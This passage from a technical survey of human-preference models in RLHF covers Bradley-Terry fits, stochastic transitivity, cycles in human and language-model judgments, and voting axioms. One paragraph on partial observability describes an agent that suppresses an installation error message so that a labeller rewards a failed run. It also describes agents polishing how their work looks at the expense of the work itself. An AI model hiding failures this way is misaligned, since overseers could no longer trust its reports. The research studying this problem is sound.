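The method adds a bonus for randomness, with weight α, to the return. The best policy π\* then no longer always picks a single action, and its probabilities reveal the advantage of each one:

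A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a|s)

Substituting this into the regret model and replacing π\* with the policy in training gives

P(τ₁ over τ₂) = σ( α Σ log π(a_t|s_t) over τ₁ − α Σ log π(a_t|s_t) over τ₂ )

Training maximises the probability of the labels under this formula. If α = 1 and the policy steps towards the goal 90% of the time and away from it 10% of the time, the formula gives odds of 9 × 9 = 81 to 1 that a labeller prefers two steps towards the goal over two steps away from it.

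DPO makes a similar substitution, but for the reward of a complete response. Contrastive preference learning makes it for the advantage of each step, so the segments can start in different states, stop in the middle of an episode and include random transitions. Like DPO, it can lower the probabilities of both options in a pair, and it produces no reward function that a developer could reuse if the environment changed.

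### Predicting what the current policy will do next

The regret model compares behaviour with an ideal that the labeller may not know. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, assume instead that labellers watch the clips, get an impression of how the current policy behaves, and imagine how it will continue. The score of a segment with L steps is

R₁ + γR₂ + … + γ^(L−2) R_(L−1) + γ^(L−1) Q̂(s_L, a_L)

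where R_k is the reward of step k. Q̂ is the labeller's estimate of the return from the last step onwards if the current policy continues. It may be wrong by up to a fixed amount ν.

Suppose the robot in the grid currently takes twice as many steps as it needs, and ignore discounting. After two steps towards the goal, it is three squares away and will lose another 6 points, for a score of −8. After two steps in the wrong direction, the score is −16. The SP3O model therefore ranks these segments the same way as the regret model. The rankings can differ when the segments have different starting points, because the SP3O score does not subtract the value of the starting state. A robot that starts two squares from the goal and moves two squares away scores −10, while one that starts ten squares away and moves two squares closer scores −18. The SP3O model predicts that labellers prefer the first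 segment, even though every step in the second was correct.

This bias towards good starting positions is less serious in training than it looks. SP3O, which uses no reward model, cuts runs of the current policy into segments, collects several answers about each pair and converts the share of wins into a difference in scores. It then makes the actions in the better segment more likely and the actions in the worse segment less likely. The starting position does not depend on the actions that follow, so its effect on the update averages out. Assmus and colleagues prove that, at the policy that produced the segments, the expected update points in the same direction as it would with the true objective.

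They also derive a trade-off in the length of segments. If labellers see N steps in total, the error in estimating a policy's value is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

√( L log(2/δ) / N ) / (1 − γ) + γ^(L−1) ν

With γ = 0.99, increasing L from 5 to 50 reduces the weight on the labeller's prediction error ν from 0.96 to 0.61. It also roughly triples the first term, because the same viewing time yields fewer comparisons. In a simulated running task, the best length increased with the number of steps labellers could see, as the formula predicts.

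Assmus and colleagues tested SP3O with segments of 5, 20 or 50 steps against three methods that compare whole runs, using three simulated robot tasks. In every task, at least one of the segment lengths beat all three methods at the longest time horizon. These results are not evidence of how people judge segments, because the labels came from the researchers' own model, with 50 simulated answers per pair and the rest of the actual run as the labeller's prediction. In another test, which aimed to reduce toxic text from a language model with 6 billion parameters, SP3O beat an online version of DPO but did about as well as P3O, an earlier method that compares complete texts. A toxicity classifier scored each sentence separately in that test, so the labels did not include a prediction of what would come next.

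### Changing what labellers judge

A developer can try to influence people to compare segments in the way the preference model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this in the delivery game in three ways. They showed some participants the partial return or the regret of each segment, with about 40 people per group. They trained others to calculate one of these quantities, with ten people per group, and tested a further set in a new spaceship game after the training. Finally, they changed only the question, with nine people per group. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?", the partial return version was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret version was "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

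The table gives the percentage of answers that match the target model if it always picks the segment with the better value.

| Intervention | Partial return: control | Partial return: after | Regret: control | Regret: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the value | 48.6 | 75.3 | 55.9 | 75.8 |
| Training | 53.7 | 75.5 | 68.8 | 75.4 |
| Training, then a new game | 60.0 | 86.3 | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| Rewording the question | 54.8 | 65.2 | 69.9 | 68.7 |

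Showing participants the values had a large effect, but this is impossible in practice because a developer who knew the reward would not need labels. Training people to judge by either partial return or regret worked in the original game. In the new game, training worked only for partial return, perhaps because regret takes more effort to calculate. Participants in the regret group reported more difficulty concentrating. They also had less room to improve, since people already tended to judge by regret without training.

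Closer agreement with a model did not always produce a better reward function. People trained to judge by partial return followed that model more closely, but the rewards learned from their answers performed comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the partial return model's identifiability problems. Training people to judge by regret did improve the learned rewards. Participants also seemed to find regret the more reasonable rule. When asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave an average of 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return.

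Changing the wording is the easiest intervention to try with real labellers, but its effect was modest and the groups were small. The researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 people in that experiment, who had failed attention and comprehension checks. In a version of the game with random teleports, a question meant to make people judge by the change in expected return instead moved them significantly towards judging by regret. Developers apparently have to test the effect of a question before relying on it.

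### Hidden events and difficult questions

All these models assume that the labeller sees what happened. In a 2024 paper on partial observability in RLHF, Lang and co-authors assume instead that the labeller sees only part of each trajectory, forms a belief about the rest and compares the expected returns under that belief. In one of their examples, an agent installs software and the labeller reads the log. The installation fails in two runs, but the agent suppresses the error message in one of them.

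Suppose a working installation is worth 4 and a failed one 0, and a labeller who sees no error message is 90% sure that the installation worked. If two installations fail and only one shows an error message, the labeller expects a return of 3.6 from the run without the message and 0 from the other, and chooses the first 97% of the time. The learned reward then includes a bonus of 3.6 for hiding errors. Lang and co-authors also describe the opposite problem, in which an agent puts effort into making good work visible and does the work itself less well.

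Even labellers who see everything find some questions harder than others, and a model that assumes they are equally consistent on every question cannot account for this. Knox and colleagues designed the delivery game so that bad driving would be easy to spot but the best route would usually be hard to find. Suppose two mistakes each cost $4. In one, the van drives back and forth on an open road, and 95% of labellers prefer the segment without the mistake. In the other, the van turns into a street that turns out several squares later to be a detour, and only 60% notice or guess correctly. The fitted gaps are 2.9 and 0.4, so the obvious mistake seems about seven times as bad as the subtle one, much as the typo in the medical answer seemed worse than the wrong dose. The policy would then learn to avoid obvious mistakes even when that meant making more expensive ones that labellers rarely catch.

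## When a single score can reproduce a set of preferences

Labellers might judge a clip by its partial return, its regret or a guess about what comes next. All of these models give each option one number and turn the difference between two numbers into a probability. A preference function need not have any such numbers behind it. Whether a score can reproduce it depends on what the score has to get right:

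- the order, so that r(a) is higher than r(b) whenever labellers choose a over b more than half the time;
- the probabilities, through some increasing link function that is the same for every pair;
- the probabilities, through the logistic link of the Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose labellers choose a over b 60% of the time, and b over c 60% of the time. The odds are 1.5 to 1 in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts odds of 2.25 to 1 for a over c, or a probability of 69.2%. When labellers compare a with c directly, they may choose a at a different rate.

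If people choose a over b 60% of the time, b over c 60% of the time, and a over c 90% of the time, neither the Bradley-Terry model nor Thurstone's model can fit their preferences. Thurstone's, for example, predicts that they would choose a over c only 69.4% of the time. A single score can still reproduce these preferences with a different link function, which is the curve that converts the gap between two scores into a choice probability. If a, b and c have scores of 2, 1 and 0, any increasing curve works if it passes through 0.6 at a gap of 1 and 0.9 at a gap of 2. Such a curve would be odd because it rises more between 1 and 2 than between 0 and 1, while the logistic and normal curves are steepest at zero.

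If they choose *a* over *c* only 55% of the time, no increasing link can fit their choices. The scores must place *a* above *b* and *b* above *c*, so the gap between *a* and *c* is larger than the gap between *a* and *b*. Any increasing link that gives a 60% chance of choosing *a* over *b* must therefore give a higher chance of choosing *a* over *c*. The order *a*, *b*, *c* still correctly predicts which option they choose more often in every pair.

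If labellers usually prefer a to b and b to c, but choose a over c only 40% of the time, their preferences form a *Condorcet cycle*. A score that matched them would have to satisfy r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a), which is impossible.

Keeping the best of several responses requires only the right order, while standard RLHF also needs gaps of the right size.

### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

Statisticians have named several conditions between "some order exists" and "the Bradley-Terry model holds". They apply to any three options a, b and c for which P(a over b) and P(b over c) are both at least 1/2.

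- *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires P(a over c) to be at least 1/2.
- *Moderate stochastic transitivity* requires it to be at least the smaller of P(a over b) and P(b over c).
- *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires it to be at least the larger of the two.

Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, arrange the usual models in a hierarchy. The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models are special cases of models that use a score with a common link. Every such model satisfies strong transitivity, which implies moderate and, in turn, weak transitivity. Some preference functions satisfy none of these conditions. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) calls a score with a common link *linear stochastic transitivity*, and its chatbot rankings assume that such a score exists.

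The three medical answers from earlier show the difference between moderate and strong transitivity. The example with two 60% preferences cannot, because its smaller and larger probabilities are the same. Labellers preferred the clean answer to the misspelt one 99% of the time, and the misspelt one to the one with the wrong dose 80% of the time. They preferred the clean answer to the one with the wrong dose 90% of the time, which is between the other two percentages and so satisfies moderate but not strong transitivity. A developer therefore could not fix the poor Bradley-Terry fit by replacing the logistic curve with another.

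Even strong transitivity does not guarantee a common link once there are four options. Suppose the probabilities are as follows:

| | over b | over c | over d |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| b | | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| c | | | 0.60 |

Every set of three satisfies the strong condition. But a beats b more often than c beats d, so under a common link the gap from a to b is larger than the gap from c to d. Adding the gap from b to c to both shows that the gap from a to c must be larger than the gap from b to d. So a should beat c more often than b beats d, but in the table it does so less often.

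### The loop condition

For the Bradley-Terry model there is an exact test, which needs no fitting. Write the log-odds of a over b as

ℓ(a, b) = log( P(a over b) / P(b over a) )

Under the model, ℓ(a, b) = r(a) − r(b). Go round the loop from a to b, from b to c and from c back to a, and add up the log-odds:

ℓ(a, b) + ℓ(b, c) + ℓ(c, a) = r(a) − r(b) + r(b) − r(c) + r(c) − r(a) = 0

If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the log-odds of the comparisons sum to zero around a loop of any length, because each reward is added once and subtracted once.

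The converse is also true, as long as no probability is exactly 0 or 1. If the log-odds sum to zero around every loop, we can pick any option z, give it a reward of 0, and give every other option x the reward r(x) = ℓ(x, z). For the loop through a, b and z, we have ℓ(a, b) + ℓ(b, z) + ℓ(z, a) = 0. Since ℓ(z, a) is −ℓ(a, z), this means ℓ(a, b) = r(a) − r(b), which is the Bradley-Terry model.

The table shows the loop sums for the example in which a beats b and b beats c 60% of the time.

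| P(a over c) | Loop sum | Logistic link | Some common link | Some order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.692 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.9 | −1.39 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0.55 | 0.61 | No | No | Yes |
| 0.4 | 1.22 | No | No | No |

The loop condition also implies that if each pair among three items gets one label, the labels are equally likely to form a cycle in either direction under the Bradley-Terry model. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, each of the two cycles has a probability of 6.4%. Cycles are therefore consistent with the model, but a clear surplus in one direction is evidence against it.

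The condition becomes very hard to satisfy as options are added. Fifty options form 1,225 pairs, each with its own probability, but there are only 49 free rewards, since one of the fifty can be set to zero. The probabilities must therefore satisfy 1,176 independent loop conditions.

A typical preference dataset contains no loops of comparisons. If each response appears in only one comparison, some set of rewards can match any preference probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so the labels alone cannot contradict the Bradley-Terry model. A misfit can appear only indirectly, when a reward model predicts preferences poorly on new pairs. Measuring transitivity requires collecting comparisons for that purpose, with the same options in several pairs.

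### What a reward model learns from a cycle

Suppose labellers choose a over b, b over c, and c over a, each with probability 2/3. The odds are 2 to 1 at every step of the loop, so the log-odds sum to 3 log 2, or about 2.08, instead of the zero that Bradley-Terry scores would give.

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these labels gives all three options the same reward, provided that labellers compare the three pairs equally often. At the best fit, the gradient of the loss is zero, which means that the model's expected number of wins for each option equals the actual number. Each option wins two thirds of its comparisons against one opponent and one third against the other, so it wins half overall. Equal rewards give each option this expected win rate, and no other rewards do, because the loss is convex and has a single minimum, apart from a constant added to all three rewards.

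The fitted model predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is 0.693, the same as for guessing, while a model with the true probabilities would have a loss of 0.637. Training a policy on this reward would not push it away from the reference policy. This is arguably a reasonable response to a cycle, since no option is better than the others overall.

The result is worse if labellers never compare a with c. The data then contain no loop, and the model fits them perfectly with rewards of 1.39, 0.69 and 0 for a, b and c. It predicts that labellers would choose a over c 80% of the time, but they would actually do so 33% of the time. Training would push the policy towards a, and nothing in the labels would indicate a problem.

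### When an order exists

With a finite number of options and no exact ties, a score that gives the right order exists if and only if the preferences contain no cycle. The "only if" part holds because each option in a cycle would have to score higher than the next, so the first would have to score higher than itself.

For the other half, suppose there are no cycles, and let each option's score be the number of options it beats more than half the time. Suppose a beats b. If b beats some option c, then a must also beat c, since otherwise c would beat a and the three would form a cycle. So a beats b and everything b beats, which makes a's score at least one higher than b's.

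The second half used only cycles of three, so any longer cycle must contain a three-cycle, provided that every pair has a winner. Researchers can therefore look for violations by checking triples. Without ties, the absence of cycles is also equivalent to weak stochastic transitivity. With ties, the absence of cycles doesn't guarantee that a score exists. If labellers are evenly split between a and b and between b and c, but prefer a to c, there is no cycle of strict preferences, yet a score that gives tied options equal numbers can't give a higher number to a than to c.

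The percentage of cycles is a crude measure because a very small change in labellers' behaviour can turn an order into a cycle. In the example, this happens if P(a over c) falls from 0.51 to 0.49. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) therefore adds a graded measure. For each set of three, it measures how far the observed win rate for one pair is from the rate implied by the other two pairs.

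### Cycles in people's choices

The best-known evidence that people have cyclic preferences comes from Amos Tversky's "Intransitivity of Preferences" (1969). Tversky offered participants a range of gambles in which a slightly larger prize came with a slightly smaller chance of winning. Some participants chose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, whose chances of winning were hard to tell apart, but chose the better chance when comparing gambles at opposite ends of the range, where the difference was obvious. Their choices therefore formed a cycle, in which they preferred each gamble to the neighbour with the smaller prize but preferred the gamble with the smallest prize to the one with the largest. Tversky had selected these participants after a first session, so his results show that such cycles can happen but not how common they are.

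Something similar could happen with long responses. A labeller might ignore small differences in accuracy and choose the better-written text each time, until those differences add up to one they can't ignore.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober replied in 2011, in "Transitivity of Preferences", that most apparent cycles are either noise or a mixture of several orders. Noise alone can produce many cycles. If a labeller compares each pair of three items once and answers by flipping a coin, the answers form a cycle 25% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, they form a cycle 12.7% of the time, even though the labeller's answers are based on a single score. An experimenter has to repeat the same questions many times to tell such cycles from real ones.

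*Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) describes a mixture model in which someone draws a ranking of the options at random for each choice and then follows it. At most two of the statements "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a" can be true in any one ranking, so the probabilities of these three preferences add up to at most 2.

The cycle with probabilities of 2/3 just meets this limit. A person who is equally likely to have the rankings a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b in mind produces exactly those numbers. Their preferences are transitive at every moment, and only their average over time has a cycle. Three probabilities of 0.9, by contrast, add up to 2.7, and no mixture of rankings can explain them. Most apparent cycles are weak enough to fall within the limit, and so they are poor evidence that anybody is irrational. (Pooling the answers of several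 people with fixed rankings has the same effect.)

This defence of human rationality is of limited help in reward modelling, because a reward model learns from the average probabilities. If these form a cycle, no single score can reproduce them, whatever caused the cycle. Noise is a smaller problem, because its effect shrinks as labels accumulate.

Rastogi and colleagues tested whether people's direct comparisons have the same distribution as comparisons derived from their numerical ratings. Using a test that makes almost no assumptions about the probabilities, they found a significant difference in real data. People could still have a hidden score when they compare two things, but that score does not seem to be the number they would write down as a rating.

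### Cycles in the judgments of language models

Most recent measurements concern language models, because developers increasingly use them as labellers and they can answer thousands of repeated questions. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, had three models choose the better of two long answers to a question. Each model judged every pair three times at a sampling temperature of zero, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then looked for cycles among sets of three answers to the same question.

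| Judge | Sets of three that form a cycle |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.3% |

These rates are well below the 25% that coin flips would produce. But judges at temperature zero give almost the same answer each time, so random noise should cause fewer of these cycles than it would with human labellers.

A preference for the answer shown first or second might explain part of the difference between the judges. If a researcher presents the pairs as a-b, b-c and c-a, a judge that always picks the first answer produces a cycle whatever the answers are. When Jahan and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, agreement with human choices fell by 2.0 percentage points for Gemini and 1.7 for Llama, and rose by 0.5 for GPT-4o. The two judges with more cycles were also more sensitive to position, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

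Jahan and colleagues give no cycle rate for people, and most of their human data could not provide one. About 70% of the sample they used to test the judges comes from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the preferred answer is the one with the higher vote total. Because each answer has a single total, these preferences cannot form a cycle. The dataset cannot show whether language models are more or less consistent than people.

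A cycle rate is hard to interpret without a baseline for noise. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' preferences among films, uses two baselines. One replaces every choice with a coin flip, and the other draws the choices from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the same data. Both keep the actual number of comparisons for each pair. If the observed rate is close to the second baseline, the data contain about as many cycles as the fitted scores would produce by chance.

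### Several orders in one model

The most thorough test on chat models is by Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven open-weight models four kinds of question: which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities has more inhabitants, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Each kind of question had 50 items, and the models compared every pair repeatedly, with four wordings and in both orders.

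The researchers measured violations of strong stochastic transitivity. For three items ranked a, b, c by Borda score (the average probability of beating the other items), they calculated how far P(a over c) fell below the larger of P(a over b) and P(b over c), using zero if it didn't. If P(a over b) and P(b over c) are both 0.60 and P(a over c) is 0.55, the shortfall is 0.05. They then averaged the shortfalls over all sets of three.

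Each probability is estimated from a limited number of answers, so some shortfall will appear by chance even if the choices follow a single score. To estimate how much, the researchers fitted an increasing but otherwise unrestricted curve that converts differences in Borda score into win probabilities, and simulated data from it. The observed shortfall was significantly larger than in the simulations for nearly all combinations of model and task. It stayed significant when they analyzed one wording and one order of presentation at a time, so position bias was not the main cause.

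For example, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Violations of transitivity were also common in factual questions, where the options have a correct order.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model holds several orders and draws one of them for each answer. They fit a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models:

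P(a over b) = Σ w_k · [ α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) · σ( r_k(a) − r_k(b) ) ]

Here w_k is the weight of order k, r_k contains its rewards, and α_k is the probability of answering at random. To check whether the extra parameters helped, they left out all the answers for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the missing ones, repeating this for each fifth. In most cases, the mixture predicted at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model. The improvement was largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and cities.

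The orders sometimes make sense. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two of its orders and 41st in the one with the largest weight. Among sets of three that include Denver, 13.8% violated strong transitivity, compared with 5.7% overall. This pattern seems better described as two different errors about Denver than as uniform noise.

Other results fit the explanation less well. The test found significant violations in nearly all 28 combinations of model and task, but in eight of the 28, the mixture put almost all its weight on one order. Multiple orders cannot explain the violations in those cases. On jokes, five of the seven models had more than one order, but the additional orders barely improved prediction. The highest count, an effective 4.9 orders for DeepSeek-R1 14B on moral dilemmas, is unreliable because the method recovered up to four orders well from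 simulated data but not five.

The test rules out a single score with independent, identically distributed noise, but a single score with correlated noise could still explain the results. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish correlated noise from several orders. In the medical example, correlated noise makes the preferences violate strong transitivity, although every labeller could have had the same order in mind. Items in the moral dilemmas also resemble each other to different degrees. For example, two men may differ only in their occupation.

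All these results concern choices made by language models, not people's votes on chat answers, so they apply most directly to pipelines in which a model provides the preference labels. A single reward fitted to such labels averages over whatever different preference orderings the labeling model has.

### Testing for transitivity and for the Bradley-Terry model

Most tests assume that preferences are transitive and look for evidence against it. If such a test finds none, preferences may be transitive, or there may be too little data. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) presents a test that instead assumes weak transitivity fails somewhere and looks for evidence that it holds. The test compares how well the data fit when the probabilities are unrestricted and when at least one set of three options has to violate transitivity. If twice the difference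 in log-likelihood exceeds 4.23, the test concludes that an order exists, with a 5% risk of error in large samples.

The test needs more data when preferences are closer to a cycle. If labellers choose a over b and b over c 60% of the time, and a over c 69.2% of the time, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the test reaches its threshold after a little over 50 comparisons per pair. If they instead choose a over c 55% of the time, which is much closer to a cycle, it needs about 420 per pair. A preference dataset with one label per pair could never pass the test. Toyoda tried it only on simulated data.

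Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, test the Bradley-Terry model itself. Under the model, the strengths u satisfy

(u(a) + u(b)) · P(a over b) = u(a)

for every pair. Their test estimates the strengths and adds up the squared deviations from this equation, with a correction for the noise in the estimated probabilities. If labellers compare all pairs of n options k times each, the smallest departure from the model that a test can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√(nk). A handful of comparisons per pair is therefore enough if there are many options, because small deviations in many pairs add up. Confirming that an order exists is harder, since a violation in just one set of three is enough to destroy it.

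Makur and Singh prove that a departure of order 1/√n from the Bradley-Terry model can be enough to make the ranking by estimated strengths differ from the ranking by Borda score. They estimate the strengths with a spectral method. The usual maximum-likelihood fit always agrees with the Borda ranking when labellers compare all pairs equally often, but may disagree with it when some pairs get more labels than others.

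### StarCraft and tennis

With enough data, any real preference function will probably fail an exact test of the Bradley-Terry model, so it is more useful to know whether dropping the model improves predictions. In *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, Lee and Chen (2025) compared it with a model that can represent cycles, using match results from the strategy video game StarCraft II and men's professional tennis. The alternative model gives every pair of players its own log-odds but restricts the table of log-odds to fairly simple patterns. Without this restriction, it could not predict matches between players who had never met, and only 1.9% of the pairs in the StarCraft training data and 6.4% in the tennis training data had played each other.

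They held back 30% of the matches for testing. The table shows how often each model picked the winner.

| | Players in training data | Bradley-Terry | Model without transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II (2010–2016) | 1,958 | 71.3% | 76.6% |
| Tennis (2000–2018) | 723 | 65.8% | 65.2% |

The measure based on predicted probabilities gave the same result: the model without transitivity was better for StarCraft and slightly worse for tennis.

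For StarCraft, Lee and Chen also report that 70% of all sets of three players violate transitivity. They count a violation whenever k usually beats j but a third player is at least as likely to beat k as to beat j. This can happen even when the three players have a clear order, so the 70% is not a rate of cycles. It is also based on probabilities that their model estimated, mostly for pairs of players who never met, so it depends on that model being right.

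Lee and Chen attribute the difference to the games themselves. StarCraft players choose among many types of unit, each effective against some types and weak against others, so a strategy can beat a strong opponent and lose to a weaker one. Tennis offers fewer such choices, and professionals have to be good at everything because opponents quickly exploit a weakness. Lee and Chen suspect that cycles are more common among amateurs, for example when one player has a strong serve and a poor baseline game.

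The tennis result also shows that additional flexibility can reduce accuracy when a single score is adequate. The model without transitivity has to estimate a more complicated pattern from the same matches, and it was 0.6 percentage points less accurate than the single-score model. In StarCraft, the single-score model was less accurate by 5.3 percentage points.

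## Many labellers and one reward

In StarCraft, cycles come from the players' strategies. Preference data can also contain cycles because it combines answers from different people, even if each person has a consistent score. Suppose three equal groups of labellers rank the options a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b. Two of the three groups prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a, which gives the earlier cycle with probabilities of 2/3. Noise in the answers makes these majorities smaller, but the cycle remains. If each group follows the Bradley-Terry model, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for its first, second and third choices, the pooled probability at each step is (0.731 + 0.731 + 0.119) / 3, or 52.7%.

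### A weak majority and a strong minority

Pooling can mislead without any cycle. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer a to b by 3 units of reward, and 40% prefer b to a by 10. On average, b is better by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 3 = 2.2 units. The pooled labels nevertheless favour a:

P(a over b) = 0.6 · σ(3) + 0.4 · σ(−10) = 0.57

In a Bradley-Terry model fitted to these labels, a's reward is 0.29 higher than b's. Making the minority's preference ten times as strong would barely change this difference, because its members already choose b almost every time.

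*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Its developer asks users whether they want to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Most users have high incomes and would rather read something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less often. This is slightly more convenient for most users and much worse for the few who need the money. The user's income is *hidden context*, the paper's term for anything that influences the labels but is not an input to the reward model.

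Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward still ranks responses by average utility if hidden context acts like ordinary noise, meaning that its effects on different responses are independent and have the same distribution. The result excludes some unusual distributions. Without such an assumption, no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons, even with unlimited labels. For example, suppose labellers make no errors, 60% of them prefer a to b by 1 unit, and the other 40% prefer b. The labels are the same whether that 40% prefer b by 1 unit or by 10, but a has the higher average utility in the first case and b in the second.

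Averaging also assumes that a unit of utility means the same for everyone. But the Bradley-Terry model measures rewards relative to the noise in people's answers, so a gap of 10 might only mean that the minority answers more consistently.

### Borda scores and Condorcet winners

If labellers compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by Borda score, which is an option's average win rate against the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for pooled labels, with a small penalty on large rewards to guarantee that a best fit exists. The result holds because the best fit matches each option's expected number of wins to its actual number, and under the model an option with a higher reward has a higher expected win rate.

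The option with the highest Borda score is not always the *Condorcet winner*, the option that beats each of the others more than half the time. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five labellers. Two rank the responses a, b, c, and three rank them c, a, b.

| | Beats a | Beats b | Beats c | Borda score | Fitted reward |
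|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | | 100% | 40% | 70% | 0.31 |
| b | 0% | | 40% | 20% | −1.24 |
| c | 60% | 60% | | 60% | 0 |

The Condorcet winner is c, but the fitted reward ranks a first and predicts that 58% of labellers prefer a to c, when only 40% do. Option a is a reasonable compromise, since two of the five labellers rank c last and nobody ranks a last. But if the three who favour c care about it strongly enough, c also has the highest average utility. The fitted reward can therefore rank options differently from average utility even when the majority prefers the option with higher average utility in every pair.

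Each labeller's contribution to a response's Borda score is the percentile at which that labeller ranks it. Moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile counts the same whether the labeller barely notices the difference or cares a lot about it. Using percentiles prevents a few people with extreme preferences from deciding the result, but it is also why the Pell Grant information loses.

As with the three medical answers, the ranking also depends on which pairs labellers see. Response a leads in the example because it always beats b. If labellers compare a with b less than a third as often as they compare the other two pairs, the Bradley-Terry fit puts c first, even though nobody's opinion has changed. In practice, developers usually draw responses from a language model, so how often the model produces a weak response like b can determine which of the two better ones gets the higher reward.

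The three labellers who favour c could exploit this by claiming to prefer b to a, which would lower a's Borda score to 40% and make c the winner. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda voting is well known for giving voters an incentive to misreport their preferences, and that reward models give labellers the same incentive.

### How often cycles appear in random rankings

Liu and colleagues calculate how likely cycles and Condorcet winners are when labellers' opinions are partly random. Each of m labellers has a strict ranking of n responses, drawn independently from the *Luce model*. In this model, every response has a positive weight. A labeller's first choice is drawn with probability proportional to its weight, the second is drawn the same way from the remaining responses, and so on. If all weights are equal, every ranking is equally likely.

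With at least three labellers, and weights that stay between two fixed positive limits, the probability of a cycle satisfies

P(cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ exp(−c₂ n)

where c₁ and c₂ do not depend on n. The probability that a Condorcet winner exists shrinks, apart from logarithmic factors, in proportion to

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉)

where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. For three labellers this is 1/√n, so a hundred times as many responses make a Condorcet winner about ten times rarer. For larger odd panels the rate approaches 1/n. Without ties, there is always a cycle if there is no Condorcet winner. The reverse is not true, since a winner can exist alongside a cycle among the responses it beats.

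Cycles become common as the number of responses increases, because the number of sets of three grows quickly. If three labellers rank three responses at random, the majority preferences form a cycle with probability 1/18, or 5.6%. Ten responses contain 120 sets of three, and on average nearly seven of them would form cycles.

However, these cycles come from the small number of labellers. In the Luce model, a random labeller prefers one response to another with a probability equal to the first response's share of their combined weight, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. The population that the labellers come from therefore has no cycle. If the weights differ and the set of responses is fixed, the majority preferences of a large enough panel follow the order of the weights. The theorems instead fix the number of labellers and let the number of responses grow. Even in a panel of three, the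 probability of a cycle drops from 5.6% with equal weights to 1.1% with rewards of 2, 1 and 0.

The limits on the weights also matter, because they push every response's chance of being a labeller's first choice toward zero as the number of alternatives grows. A response with 100 times the weight of each alternative is the first choice half the time against 100 alternatives, but only about 1% of the time against 10,000. This might be realistic for poems, but it is less realistic for a question with one correct answer and thousands of wrong ones.

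Real disagreements have more structure than independent random draws. Groups with shared values, like the three groups above, can produce a cycle that persists however many people vote. Structure can also rule cycles out. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if options lie on a line and everyone prefers options closer to their own ideal point, the majority preferences of an odd number of voters contain no cycle. Labellers who disagree only about the ideal length of a response might fit this case. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that uniformly random rankings can be unrealistic and cite one published case of cyclic preferences in real data. In a simulation with three responses and random proportions of the six possible rankings, about 6% of the populations had a cycle. Their theorems show how easily a few labellers with many options can produce cycles, but provide little evidence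 about how often people's actual opinions are cyclic.

### Axioms from voting theory

Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, and it judges voting rules by the conditions, or *axioms*, that they satisfy. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of them to reward models:

- *Pareto optimality*: if every labeller prefers a to b, then a gets the higher reward.
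- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if the majority preferences form an order that the reward model can express, the rewards follow that order.

A Bradley-Terry fit with a free score for each response satisfies Pareto optimality when labellers compare all pairs equally often, because it then ranks responses by Borda score, and a response that everyone prefers to another has the higher Borda score. It fails pairwise majority consistency, as the example with five labellers shows. Ge and colleagues prove that the fit can fail both conditions if the reward must be a weighted sum of features. Their proof covers the Bradley-Terry loss and most other convex losses.

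We can call the counterexample's two features length and accuracy, measured relative to response c. Two thirds of labellers value length and accuracy equally. The other third care only about responses being short.

| | Length | Accuracy | Score for the majority | Score for the minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

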